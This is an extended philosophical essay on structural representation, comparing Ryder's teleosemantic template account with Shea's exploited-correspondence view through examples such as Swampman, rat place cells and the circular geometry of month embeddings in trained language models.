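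Dendrites can also combine their inputs, which lets a cell find correlations that no pair of detectors would reveal. Older American quarters have George Washington on one side and an eagle on the other, and an observer sees one side at a time. Suppose the first dendrite receives input from a bird detector and a Washington detector, and the second from detectors for roundness and silveriness. The first can learn to respond to a bird or Washington but not both, and the second to things that are both round and silvery.

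| In view | First dendrite: bird or Washington, not both | Second dendrite: round and silvery | Equal shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter, heads up | active | active | yes |
| Quarter, tails up | active | active | yes |
| Patch of grass | silent | silent | yes |
| Sparrow | active | silent | no |
| Silver button | silent | active | no |

Ryder writes that these two dendrites will always match, but the last two rows are exceptions. A real cell would need further inputs, such as size, to distinguish quarters from sparrows and buttons. The example still shows how the rule can tune a cell to a kind of thing that none of its detectors picks out.

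Most of a pyramidal cell's inputs come from other cells in the cortex, which are learning in the same way. A cell learning to respond to cats can use signals from cells that already respond to fur or to mice. The connections among cells thus come to match the relations among things in the world, which makes the network a dynamic model like the orrery. The network can also fill in what the senses miss, so a cell that responds to tigers can become active when only a twitching tail is in view.

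### Why the cell represents the bird and not the beak

The bird cell fires because of beaks and feathers, so it may seem better to say that it represents those features rather than birds. Which description is right affects which firings count as mistakes. When a puppet with a beak and feathers makes the cell fire, the firing is a mistake if the cell represents birds, but not if it represents beaks and feathers.

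Ryder's answer depends on what he calls a source of correlation, which is whatever explains why a cluster of properties occurs together. Birds' shared evolutionary history explains why an animal with a beak tends to have feathers, lay eggs and build nests. Water's chemical structure explains why clear liquids that dissolve salt also freeze and boil at certain temperatures. Screwdrivers are alike because of what people use them for. The idea comes from accounts of natural kinds by Richard Boyd, Hilary Kornblith and Millikan, who extends it to artefacts and individuals.

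On Ryder's theory, cells that respond to sources gave animals two advantages over cells that only linked pairs of features. First, a source has many signs, so the cell can still detect it when some are missing. Second, further learning is easier. Once two dendrites respond in agreement to beaks and feathers, the cell can more easily link song and nests to the same cluster. Ryder argues that these advantages explain why evolution favoured the mechanism. If so, its design principle is that each cell should correspond to a source of correlation, and a response to the puppet is an error.

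This also gives the cell a stable content. When a dendrite adds birdsong to its inputs, the list of signs changes but their source stays the same. If the cell represented the signs themselves, its content would change whenever it learned something about birds.

The argument is good but not conclusive. Clusters of properties and their sources have always occurred together, so natural selection could not have favoured cells that tracked one without the other. Ryder therefore has to rely on what explains the benefit. The source does seem to explain it best, because it is the reason that unfamiliar members of the kind will have the same features. But this is an argument from plausibility, and Ryder offers no evidence about how the cortex evolved.

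Under the design principle, the cell should correspond to some source, and its history determines which one. Suppose a cell with five dendrites is coming to respond to cats. One day a dog, seen in poor conditions, makes it fire. Three dendrites match and two don't, and one of those two changes its connections in a way that suits dogs. Later encounters with cats undo the change. The dog affected the cell but set back the matching that the cell has since achieved, so Ryder compares the dog to the rock that fell into the scale modeler. Cats explain the cell's success, so they are its template. If dogs had kept appearing until they explained the matching instead, the cell would have come to represent dogs. If both continued to explain it, the cell would be equivocal, treating two kinds as one.

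### How well the neuroscience supports SINBAD

Ryder presents SINBAD as a hypothesis about the cortex. Some of its support comes from psychology. People are poor at noticing that two features go together unless the link is obvious and nearly perfect, but they do much better when several features all go together, which is the pattern SINBAD cells should detect.

Usher accepts that signals travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, as the theory requires, but doubts the learning rule. To find its fair share, a dendrite needs the total divided by the number of dendrites. That number is not available at any one dendrite, and it changes as dendrites grow or die. Usher also suspects that the rule might make it possible to learn patterns too complicated for any person or animal to learn, and suggests comparing learning under the rule with the progress of infants.

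In the outline of *Models in the Brain*, which cites work up to 2013, Ryder calls the relevant neuroscience "fledgling" and any conclusions about the cortex's design principles tentative. Ryder adds that various learning rules and physiological mechanisms could implement the idea, which would answer Usher's complaint about division. This variety also makes the idea harder to test, since evidence against one rule leaves the others possible.

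The two-stage account could hold without SINBAD, but its conclusions about particular cells depend on it. If the cortex only linked pairs of features, as older theories of association proposed, its design principle would be to copy pairings such as thunder with lightning. That principle would give no reason to think a cell represents birds rather than beaks.

### Could statistics do the work instead?

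Usher's main objection, described earlier, is the philosophical one that a cell's usefulness does not determine what it represents. Usher's statistical alternative is close to what Eliasmith (2005) calls the statistical dependence hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists Usher's theory and SINBAD together because both require causal contact between a cell and what it represents.

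Usher determines what a cell represents by comparing how likely it is to fire given each possible cause, rather than how likely each cause is given that it fires. A nervous animal's alarm cell may fire a hundred times for every five predators, so when it fires there is probably no danger. But if it fires for nearly every predator and only a small fraction of rustling leaves, it represents predators, even though most of its alarms are false. On this view, errors are a normal result of noisy processing and don't require a malfunction. Ryder can agree that errors don't require a malfunction, because the cell that responded to a dog was not broken either.

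Ryder objects that statistics tend to pick out the wrong thing. Cells respond best when conditions are best, so the strongest statistical link may be with cats in good light rather than with cats in general. In an invented example, a cat is in view on a tenth of all occasions, and half of those cats are in good light. A cell fires on 95% of occasions with a cat in good light, 55% with a cat in poor light and 2% with no cat. The probability of firing is 95% given a cat in good light but 75% given a cat, so Usher's comparison favours cats in good light.

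Another measure, mutual information, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over all occasions. With these figures, the cell's firing carries more information about cats (0.24 bits) than about cats in good light (0.17 bits). But if the cell fires for only 10% of cats in poor light, it carries more information about cats in good light (0.20 bits) than about cats (0.14 bits). By this measure, an animal with decent night vision would have a cell for cats and one with poor night vision would have a cell for cats in good light, which is an odd reason for the two cells to differ in content.

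A statistical theorist might exclude lighting because it only affects how well the animal can see. Ryder replies that this assumes the answer, since which conditions merely affect detection depends on what the cell is detecting. Good light helps an animal see a tuba, for example, but it needs darkness to see stars. Ryder's theory instead excludes lighting because it doesn't explain why fur, whiskers and purring go together.

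Statistics also can't separate exact duplicates, such as two planes of the same shape. Ryder mentions a child who has lost a toy and wants that very toy back, not another just like it. Only history links the child's thought to one toy and not the other.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same issue for kinds. Twin Earth's rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Most philosophers accept that people there think about XYZ when they use the word "water". Usher disagrees, and asks us to suppose that water in Europe and America differs in some particle that affects none of its properties. Theories based on history would then imply that Europeans and Americans share no thoughts about water. I don't think this objection works against Ryder. A particle that affects no properties can't explain why water's properties go together,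 so it would not make the two waters different sources of correlation.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to basing content on history comes from Donald Davidson. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to discuss philosophy. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on most versions of teleosemantics his thoughts have no content.

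In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder accepts this and tries to make it less shocking. Most people already agree that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, since he has never had contact with her. If SINBAD is right, he has no concept of water or red either, because experience shapes the whole cortex. None of Swampman's cells has a template, so none determinately represents anything.

Swampman's internal structures match Davidson's house as well as Davidson's own do, and this match explains why Swampman finds the door. Ryder therefore allows him the same pragmatic kind of content as the rock shaped like a house. Swampman also has states that play the causal roles of beliefs and desires, but he lacks a standard that would make some of them mistaken. Davidson could mistake a beech for an elm because elms were the template for the model he was using.

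Ryder also describes Swampwoman, a chance creation who looks like Millikan but whose brain only poorly resembles hers. Swampwoman gets around badly because her internal structures match very little in her environment. Few people would say that she has a great many false beliefs about Millikan's cats and family. But people might well say this of Millikan if someone scrambled her brain into exactly the same state. The two brains would be physically identical, so only history could justify the difference. This is Ryder's most persuasive point, and it supports the role of history in error better than it supports the claim that Swampman has no thoughts.

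Swampman poses a harder problem if he lives for another thirty years and takes up chess. Millikan's theory has the uncomfortable implication that he could become a grandmaster without ever representing a bishop. His learning mechanism arose by chance and has no function, and Roloff notes that a producer without a function can't pass one on to its products. Whatever the mechanism produces therefore has no derived function. The same seems to follow for Ryder, because although Swampman's new chess model would have a template, no process of selection would have settled what the model should copy from it.

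Garson and Papineau's account of function avoids this because it holds that trial-and-error learning creates functions by itself. Swampman's connections could therefore acquire functions as soon as rewards favoured one connection over another. Garson and Papineau say that the choice between their account and Millikan's may not be "worth fighting over", because evolution produced every familiar mechanism of trial-and-error learning. But evolution didn't produce Swampman's, so in his case the choice matters, because it determines whether learning can give his connections functions.

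Shea takes a similar position, as Landau and Keren explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). On Shea's view, Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but acquires it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This seems the most reasonable view of his later life, but it doesn't cover what he learns only by watching, since no feedback shapes that learning. Learning of this kind led Ryder to the two-stage account.

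Other theories of function and content don't depend on the distant past. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini ground a part's function in what it contributes now to an organism's goals, such as survival. Timothy Schroeder, whose work Ryder cites as a reply to the Swampman objection, appeals to feedback that keeps a system in a certain state. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) ties content to the capacities an agent uses to evaluate and improve its own representations. Swampman's heart keeps him alive from the first moment, and he can correct himself as well as Davidson could, so on theories like these his states can have content immediately.

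Such theories fit how people would treat Swampman if they met him. They have more trouble explaining failure, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to survival now. A defender has to appeal to what hearts usually do in animals of that kind, but Swampman is the only one of his kind. The lost toy is also a problem, because two identical toys would contribute equally to the child's present goals.

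### What follows for copies of a trained system

Swampman is imaginary, but people copy artificial neural networks every day. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, and anyone with the file of weights can run an exact duplicate. Landau and Keren argue that large language models make the question raised by Swampman practical, since these systems did not evolve and any content they have must come from something like learning, design or use.

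An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from Swampman because its weights come from the original's, which training shaped. Ryder allows that a modeller can copy a plane from photographs and still produce a model of the plane, so on Ryder's account a copied network should represent whatever the original did. Shea's account plausibly implies the same, because the copy's structure results from the feedback that shaped the original. If the original has functions because it contributes to its users' goals, a copy that does the same job has them too.

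The theories disagree about a network file that came from a random number generator and happened to be identical to the trained one. On Ryder's account, this network has no content beyond the pragmatic kind. On Shea's, it has no content at first, and it may never acquire any if nobody updates its weights or otherwise acts on its successes and failures. On accounts based on present contribution, it has the same functions as the trained network as soon as someone uses it for the same job. Testing the two networks' behaviour could not settle the disagreement, because they would respond identically to every input.

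More realistically, suppose a delivery robot learns the streets of Oconomowoc, and its owner copies its network into a robot in Blow-me-down, whose streets happen to fit the network equally well. On Ryder's account, the copy still represents Oconomowoc, and the second robot succeeds by luck. On accounts based on present contribution, the copy represents Blow-me-down from the first delivery. On Shea's account, its content could shift as successful deliveries in the new town begin to explain the robot's behavior. Ryder's account also allows a shift, but only if the network keeps learning and the new streets come to explain its structure. If a street in Blow-me-down later closes, the copy is out of date on accounts based on present contribution, while on Ryder's it never represented that street.

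## What use adds: structure that later processing or a reader depends on

On Ryder's account, a room does not represent the dial on its thermostat, because nobody uses the room's temperature to find out the dial's setting. Many philosophers give use a much larger role, holding that an internal structure represents something because a system relies on it to get something done, and that how the structure arose matters less or not at all. Their central notion is exploited correspondence, a structural correspondence that a system's processing depends on and that helps explain the system's success at a task. Shea gives the most detailed account of it.

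### Sensitivity and success

A structural correspondence matches a relation among vehicles, V, with a relation among things in the world, H. Newman's objection was that some V will always match. Shea answers it by restricting both V and H. The system's later processing must be sensitive to V. H must be relevant to the system's task, and the match between V and H must help explain why the system succeeds. Williams treats causal sensitivity and relevance to success as separate questions.

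In an example of Shea's, which Williams repeats, each of twenty neurons in a woman's brain responds to the face of a different neighbour. The neurons differ slightly in hue, and by chance the redder ones respond to the taller neighbours. This match is very unlikely, since there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair twenty hues with twenty heights, and "redder than" is a natural relation. But the hues represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes the colour difference between two neurons as its input. If someone could harmlessly dye all the neurons the same colour, the woman would behave exactly as before.

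Shea also requires the sensitivity to be systematic. The same relation between different pairs of vehicles should have the same kind of effect, and if the relation comes in degrees, the effect should too. For example, if a one-millisecond gap between two neurons' firing has a small effect on what happens next and a three-millisecond gap has a large effect, a two-millisecond gap should have an effect in between.

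Sensitivity alone leaves too many candidates for H. In another of Williams's examples, distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to those internal distances. But the asteroids have never affected whether a frog caught a fly, so the match explains none of the frog's successes.

This requires a standard of success. Shea takes one from the processes that make behaviour persist: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the individual's own survival. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and they have kept doing so because many of those things were nutritious flies, so snapping at a pellet is a failure. Like Ryder's account, Shea's relies on history, but the relevant history is the past consequences of a behaviour rather than how a structure was made.

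A relation can meet both requirements and still not represent a relation. A person's eyes turn inward more when looking at closer objects. Suppose that one cell's firing rate represents the direction of the left eye, another's represents the direction of the right eye, and reaching movements depend on the difference between the two rates. For Shea, that difference represents how far away the object is, because this explains successful reaching. Since the difference represents a fact about the object rather than a relation between the eyes, it isn't a structural representation.

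### Place cells

The standard example of an exploited correspondence comes from the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one particular area. The nearness of two places corresponds to the co-activation of their cells, the tendency of one cell's firing to set off the other's. Cells for adjoining places fire one after another as the rat explores, which could strengthen the connections between them. According to Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, cells that are physically next to each other are no more likely to stand for neighbouring places than two cells picked at random.

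Place cells also fire offline, when the rat's current surroundings are not driving them. Before a rat sets out, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they would along the route ahead. Shea supposes that rats use these sequences to choose short routes.

Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D through either B or C. In this invented example, the cells for A, B and D take 20 milliseconds to fire in sequence, and the cells for A, C and D take 35. If each millisecond corresponds to 2 centimetres, the routes are 40 and 70 centimetres long, and a rat that picks the quicker sequence takes the shorter route. Now suppose the connection between the cells for C and D is too strong, so that the second sequence takes only 18 milliseconds. The rat will then take the longer route. Its choice depends on the delays, and is a good one only if the delays match the distances.

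On Shea's account, the co-activation of two place cells therefore represents that two places are close together. Which places they are normally depends on where the rat is when each cell fires, but the pattern of co-activation can sometimes determine this too. For example, a new cell with no sensory input but suitable connections to the cells for places B and D would represent a place between them.

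A structure can represent one relation even when it matches another more accurately. Suppose nearby places usually have similar lighting, and the delays match differences in brightness even better than they match distances. Co-activation would still represent distance, because a short route gets the rat to its food sooner whatever the lighting. Brightness could help explain the rat's success only through its link with distance.

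In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) replies to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who points out that rats might use the same cells in different ways. A rat might plan from a stored list of the pairs of places it has travelled between. Co-activation would then not represent nearness, even if it had helped to build the list. Or the rat might run through one chain of cells at a time and compare how long the chains take, as in the example above. Shea counts this as structural representation but agrees with Camp that it shouldn't be called a "cognitive map". For that, activity would have to spread across the whole network, so that a single pattern represented the layout of much of the rat's surroundings.

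It is also uncertain whether rats use this offline activity to navigate. The neuroscientist John Krakauer sees little evidence that they do. Shea cites newer evidence from humans but grants that the matter is not settled. Rats may instead rely on a successor representation, which records, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit each of the others afterwards. Place cells therefore illustrate what exploiting a correspondence would involve, but do not prove that brains do it.

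### Content that nothing uses yet

A road map can show which towns a flood would cut off before its reader has learned to use it to find this out. In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues use such cases to argue against all teleosemantic theories, which base content on function. They hold that any theory of content fit for cognitive science must allow for such unexploited content, and that teleosemantic theories cannot.

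The objection is strongest when an animal learns. Suppose a young rat's place cells have the right pattern of co-activation, but at first the rat uses each cell only to remember what it found at the corresponding location. Later its brain starts to compare sequences, and the rat begins to take short cuts. We would naturally say that the rat already had an accurate map and learned to use it. On Shea's account, co-activation represented nothing until the comparisons began, so the rat acquired its map without any change to the place cells or their connections.

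Shea can say that at the earlier stage the correspondence was only potentially exploitable, because the rat's brain could readily become sensitive to it. This explains why the rat improved so quickly, without assuming that the pattern already had content. The reply is reasonable, but how readily a brain could become sensitive to something is a matter of degree, and it seems odd to say that the rat had no map at all the day before its first short cut.

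A system that exploits a correspondence may differ very little from one that doesn't. Cummins describes a toy car that carries a card with a winding slit. The turning wheels pull the card along, and a pin in the slit steers the car. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets round. Given that getting round is the car's task, Shea counts the correspondence as exploited, because the distance the car has rolled determines which part of the slit steers it. If a sensor constantly detected the car's position and moved the card to match, Shea would no longer count the correspondence as exploited, because the card would then work as a list of instructions, one for each position.

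Cummins's view has the opposite problem, because it sets no limit on what a representation might turn out to contain. With practice, someone could learn to tell a map's age from how yellow the paper is, but the map doesn't represent its age. Ryder's account sets a better limit. The surveyors copied nothing into the yellowing, but they did copy the positions of the roads and rivers, so the map represented the facts from which a flood's effects follow, even when nobody was drawing that conclusion.

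### Modellers, readers and keys

The user of a road map is a person, who can decide which of its features to pay attention to. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, ask what makes a scientific model represent its target, the part of the world it is about. They require any answer to explain how people can learn about the target by studying the model. People can't learn about cats in this way from the word "cat", for example by counting its letters.

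On Frigg and Nguyen's own account, the modeller uses a model to refer to a target and treats some of the model's features as the ones that matter. The model comes with a key that translates these into features the target could have. The modeller then attributes those features to the target, rightly or wrongly.

Frigg and Nguyen mention a hydraulic machine that Phillips and Newlyn built to represent an economy. Suppose the key for reading the machine equates one litre of water with one million pounds. If the savings tank gains 3 litres, the user concludes that savings will rise by £3 million. If they rise by £2 million instead, the machine has misrepresented the economy. The colour of the pipes isn't in the key, so it represents nothing. A key can also connect features that are nothing alike, which fits Frigg and Nguyen's view that a representation need not be a copy of its target.

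A brain or a network has no modeller to supply a key to what its structures represent. A key inside the system would also need interpreting, which would require another key, and so on. This regress stops only if something determines what the structures represent without needing to be interpreted.

For Ryder, design principles can determine what a model's features stand for. The scale a modeler uses determines how long a real wing a plastic one stands for, whether or not anyone knows the scale. For Shea, later processing and the task determine this together. If a later process compares delays to help an animal reach food, the comparison makes timing the feature that matters, and the task makes timing stand for distance.

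The scale of the mapping is harder for Shea to fix. A millisecond might correspond to 2 centimetres or to 3, and a rat that only picks the quicker of two sequences will take the same route either way. The scale matters only when the rat needs to know how long a route is, for instance to judge whether it can fetch the food before a cat comes back. A modeller can simply specify the scale, but Shea chooses the mapping that best explains the animal's successes and accepts that the content is vague where several mappings explain them equally well.

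Later processing can't create the relation among the vehicles by itself, though. Gallistel accepts correspondences that exist only through an "interpretive code", such as the one between written numerals and masses. The numerals have no physical order, but a reader who knows the code can order them. Shea objects that this allows far too many correspondences. If a device stores a separate reaction to each of ten symbols, the similarities among the reactions define a relation among the symbols, and this relation is bound to match something, which is the same problem as with the invented relation "kin". Shea therefore requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how later processing reacts to them, as the delays between place cells do.

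A researcher can use a probe to translate a neural network's activations into, say, positions along a road, and so find out which town a sentence mentions. A forester can likewise use a tree's rings to find out its age, but the rings do not represent that age for the tree. Nor does the probe make the activations represent positions for the network. On Shea's account, the activations represent positions for the network only if later layers are sensitive to the pattern and the network's success depends on what the pattern corresponds to. Experimenters have to test these conditions separately from the probing.

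### Detectors, maps and content

A detector is a mechanism that responds to a particular kind of stimulus and has a particular effect, like a light-sensitive cell in the eye. Many defenders of structural representation think detectors represent only marginally or not at all. They argue that more map-like representations differ from detectors by exploiting a structural correspondence. Morgan, Facchin and others reply that detectors exploit structural correspondences too.

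Artiga explains the objection with a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats. Suppose that the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and that the calls are 20,000 times higher in frequency than ordinary background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the firing rates then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times higher" between the sound frequencies. The cricket escapes because its cell is on when there is a bat and off when there isn't, so the cricket seems to be exploiting the correspondence.

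In Artiga's view, this shows only that the definition is too loose. The cricket's escape depends on each state occurring with the right sound, not on any relation between the states. If a drug made the active cell fire 100 times faster, but bats and only bats still activated it, the cricket would escape just as often. A stricter definition would require success to depend on the match between the relations.

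That excludes the cricket but not the honeybee. A bee can learn to associate yellow with nectar, and the connection in its brain is useful because yellow flowers keep producing nectar. If a child paints the flowers pink, bees may learn to associate pink with nectar and will do badly once the paint has gone. Their success depends on a match between the connection in the brain and the relation between colour and nectar, but the mechanism may be just two connected detectors. Shea's demand for sensitivity probably excludes this case as well, because activity passes along the connection but nothing else in the bee need respond to the connection's strength.

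Artiga's deeper worry is about the cases that survive. Place cells are such a persuasive example because a rat can use them offline, to deal with places where it isn't, and dealing with what is absent is itself a good sign of representation. If detectors also depend on structural correspondences, at least loosely, then perhaps the rat's map is so clearly representational because of its offline use rather than the correspondence. Artiga also doubts that the additions to the definition belong together. A detector can work offline, as a body clock does when it keeps time for days without daylight. And a brain can be sensitive to a relation but use it in only one way. According to one hypothesis, when the neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in step, the brain treats the two as features of one object, and the relation indicates nothing else.

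This counts against the idea that exploited correspondence marks out the paradigm cases of representation. It is a much smaller problem for Shea, who accepts that detectors represent. Exploited correspondence still determines which relations among vehicles have content, and its explanation of why the hues of neurons represent nothing holds equally well whether or not the cricket's cell is a representation.

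Krakauer objects that a notion of representation loose enough to cover such simple systems can't support a theory of the mind. Shea replies that physicists need general relativity to explain the orbit of Mercury but not the flight of a cannonball, yet relativity applies to cannonballs too. Similarly, a simple system can have representations even if we can explain what it does without mentioning them. This analogy assumes that whatever makes the rat's map a representation is also present in the simpler systems, which Artiga's argument gives us reason to doubt.

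Some philosophers, including Daniel Hutto, doubt that basic cognition involves content at all. People who use maps already understand that a map is about somewhere and might be wrong. In a rat's brain, some cells affect others, and the effects are useful because the cells' structure matches the rat's surroundings. Saying that the brain uses this match as people use maps may assume the content that needs explaining. An enzyme also works because its shape fits a certain molecule, and natural selection favoured it for that reason, but it does not represent the molecule.

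Shea's account can exclude the enzyme, because the enzyme acts on its molecule directly and performs no calculation on anything that stands in for it. The rat's brain does perform such a calculation, if the planning hypothesis is right. A sceptic can still object that the mismatch between delays and distances fully explains the rat's wrong turn, so calling the delays false adds nothing. But this explanation is incomplete unless it specifies what the delays ought to match. They fail to match countless things, including the distances in every other cage, and Shea's account explains why only the failure to match this cage matters. It remains disputed whether a standard of this kind is enough for truth and falsehood, or only for something simpler.

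### When building and use disagree

Ryder and Shea agree on most cases, because processes that build models usually exist to supply them to something that uses them. Ryder also requires a model to have a use, but adds in a footnote that the model may be "actually or normatively" put to it, so a model can qualify if something is supposed to use it, even if nothing does.

Suppose a rat's brain adjusts the connections between its place cells to match distances, as it evolved to do, but an injury has cut the pathway through which those connections affect the rat's choice of route. On Shea's account, co-activation of the place cells no longer represents distance, because the remaining processing is not sensitive to it. On Ryder's account, it still does, because the planning system is supposed to use it. If the pathway heals and the rat immediately starts taking short cuts, Ryder's description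 seems better, because the injury blocked the rat's use of its map without destroying the map.

Ryder's own condition rules out a copied relation as representational if nothing was ever supposed to use it. Evolution is unlikely to produce such a case anyway, because it favours copying only for its effects. The layout of the primary visual cortex looks like an example, since neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. But Artiga describes a hypothesis on which the layout only saves energy, because cells for nearby points need strong connections and short connections use less energy. If that is the whole explanation, the layout doesn't have the function of matching anything, and moving the cells without changing their connections would make no difference to what the animal sees. Ryder and Shea can then agree that the layout represents nothing, even though it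 looks far more like a map than anything in the hippocampus does.

Shea's and Ryder's accounts disagree more sharply about by-products. In the scale modeler's planes, thick parts cool slowly and set denser. Suppose a workshop starts using its models to service the original planes. A robot weighs slices of each model to decide how long a rivet each part of the fuselage needs, and the workshop keeps the method because the rivets fit. On Shea's account, the densities now represent thickness, and if a bad batch of plastic sets unevenly, the model misrepresents the plane. On Ryder's account, the new use doesn't change what the model represents. The robot is inferring thickness from a side effect, and bad plastic makes that inference unreliable without making the model wrong.

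The disagreement may not last. If the workshop later has to buy new plastic and chooses one that also sets denser in the thick parts, because the robot relies on that difference, then copying thickness into density has become part of what the machine is for. Natural selection can likewise turn a useful by-product into a function over many generations.

Some groups of neurons fall into repeating cycles by themselves. Suppose the ten stages of one such cycle happen to match ten stages in the life of a fruit tree, and an animal comes to use the short gaps between the neural stages to judge the long gaps between the tree's. Shea accepts that an accidental match can gain content through such use, even though the tree did nothing to shape the cycle. On Ryder's account the cycle has no template, so it has only the pragmatic content of a rock that happens to look like a house. Ryder could reply that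 if the animal's brain tried several cycles during learning and kept the one that fitted, the tree did shape the brain. But the tree would have done so through the results of using the cycle, which is the kind of history Shea relies on. Shea's verdict is easier to accept here. If the cycle drifts and the animal arrives before the fruit is ripe, the animal has made a mistake about the tree, and it's hard to see why that should depend on where the cycle came from.

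## What training copies into a neural network

The fruit tree played no part in producing the neural cycle that matched it. Training, by contrast, fits a neural network's structure to data, and researchers have traced some of that structure to the statistics that produced it. Training is therefore a good test of Ryder's idea that the process that builds a model determines which of its relations represent. Like the automatic scale modeler, training shapes a product to fit an input, but no builder has specified which relations training should copy.

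### From text to a geometry of activations

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a large language model learns. The network receives text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context.

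Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If a text contains "snow fell for most of January" and the network gives "January" a probability of 20% after "most of", the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. If the probability rises to 21%, the loss falls to 1.56. Training repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

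Tokens that occur in similar contexts call for similar predictions, and the network ends up giving them nearby vectors, even though the training procedure doesn't specify distances between activations. The weight updates made during training on text therefore produce a geometry of activations. It is hard to find out which relations in the text become which relations among the vectors, but for one simple kind of network there is a mathematical answer.

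### Why the months form a circle

In large language models, the activations for the twelve months tend to form a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle by starting with word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives every word one fixed vector, its embedding. Word2vec learns only from co-occurrence statistics, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other.

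For two words i and j, let P(i) and P(j) be how often each occurs, and let P(i, j) be how often they occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. Their co-occurrence score is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often.

Training word2vec amounts, to a good approximation, to choosing vectors so that the dot product of any two comes as close as possible to the score for their words. A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it is large when two long vectors point the same way. This is word2vec's copying rule, as "multiply every distance by k" was the scale modeler's. (Rotating all the vectors together would change no dot product, so training leaves the direction of any one month free.)

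The explanation assumes that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, should score about the same as November and December. Real text comes close to this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports that in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average score for each interval accounts for 87% of the variation in scores among pairs of months.

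Let c(d) be the score for months that are d months apart. The year wraps round, so c(11) = c(1), c(10) = c(2), and so on. These made-up scores fall with distance, as the real ones do:

| Interval d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score c(d) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The full matrix of scores has a row and a column for each month. January's row is 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8. The matrix is circulant, meaning that each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

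The best vectors come from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of twelve numbers, one per month, that the matrix merely multiplies by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Take the wave whose value in month m is cos(2πkm/12), which completes k cycles a year. The matrix turns its value in month m into the sum over d, from 0 to 11, of c(d)cos(2πk(m + d)/12). If we expand the cosine, the sine terms for d and 12 − d cancel, because the two intervals have the same score. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

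λ(k) = the sum over d of c(d)cos(2πkd/12)

For one cycle a year, this gives

λ(1) = 1.2 + 2(0.8 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.866) − 0.1 = 2.61

The same sum gives the other eigenvalues:

| Cycles per year, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ(k) | 5.10 | 2.61 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

From k = 1 to k = 5, each cosine wave has a partner, a sine wave with the same eigenvalue. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The wave for k = 0 is constant, so it gives every month the same coordinate and does nothing to separate them. The next strongest waves are the pair for k = 1, which place month m at

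(0.66 cos(30m°), 0.66 sin(30m°))

where 0.66 is √(2 × 2.61/12). Each month is therefore 30 degrees further round a circle than the one before. The pair for k = 2 adds a smaller circle, of radius 0.39, which the months go round twice a year. In a three-dimensional plot, one of these extra waves bends the ring into a saddle, the shape of a Pringle crisp.

Karkada and colleagues prove this result for word2vec-style embeddings with enough dimensions to keep every wave, assuming that the words are evenly spaced and the symmetry is exact. They prove a related result for sequences that don't wrap round. It predicts that historical years form an open curve, as they do in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The real curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't co-occur with others in the usual way. The embeddings therefore copy irregularities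 in the text as well as the overall pattern.

The proof does not cover large language models, whose vectors change with context and pass through many layers. Karkada and colleagues tested one by giving Google's Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is", followed by each month in turn, and found that its activations closely matched the predicted circle. The word "May" sits out of place in word embeddings because it is also a verb. It stays out of place throughout Gemma's layers if it is the whole prompt, but with the longer prompt the distortion fades from layer to layer. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-token training and finds that concepts emerge as the principal components of the training statistics, the directions in which those statistics vary most. That makes it less surprising that a theory of word2vec should fit Gemma,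 but nobody has yet derived the circle for a full language model.

### Deleting the months' own statistics

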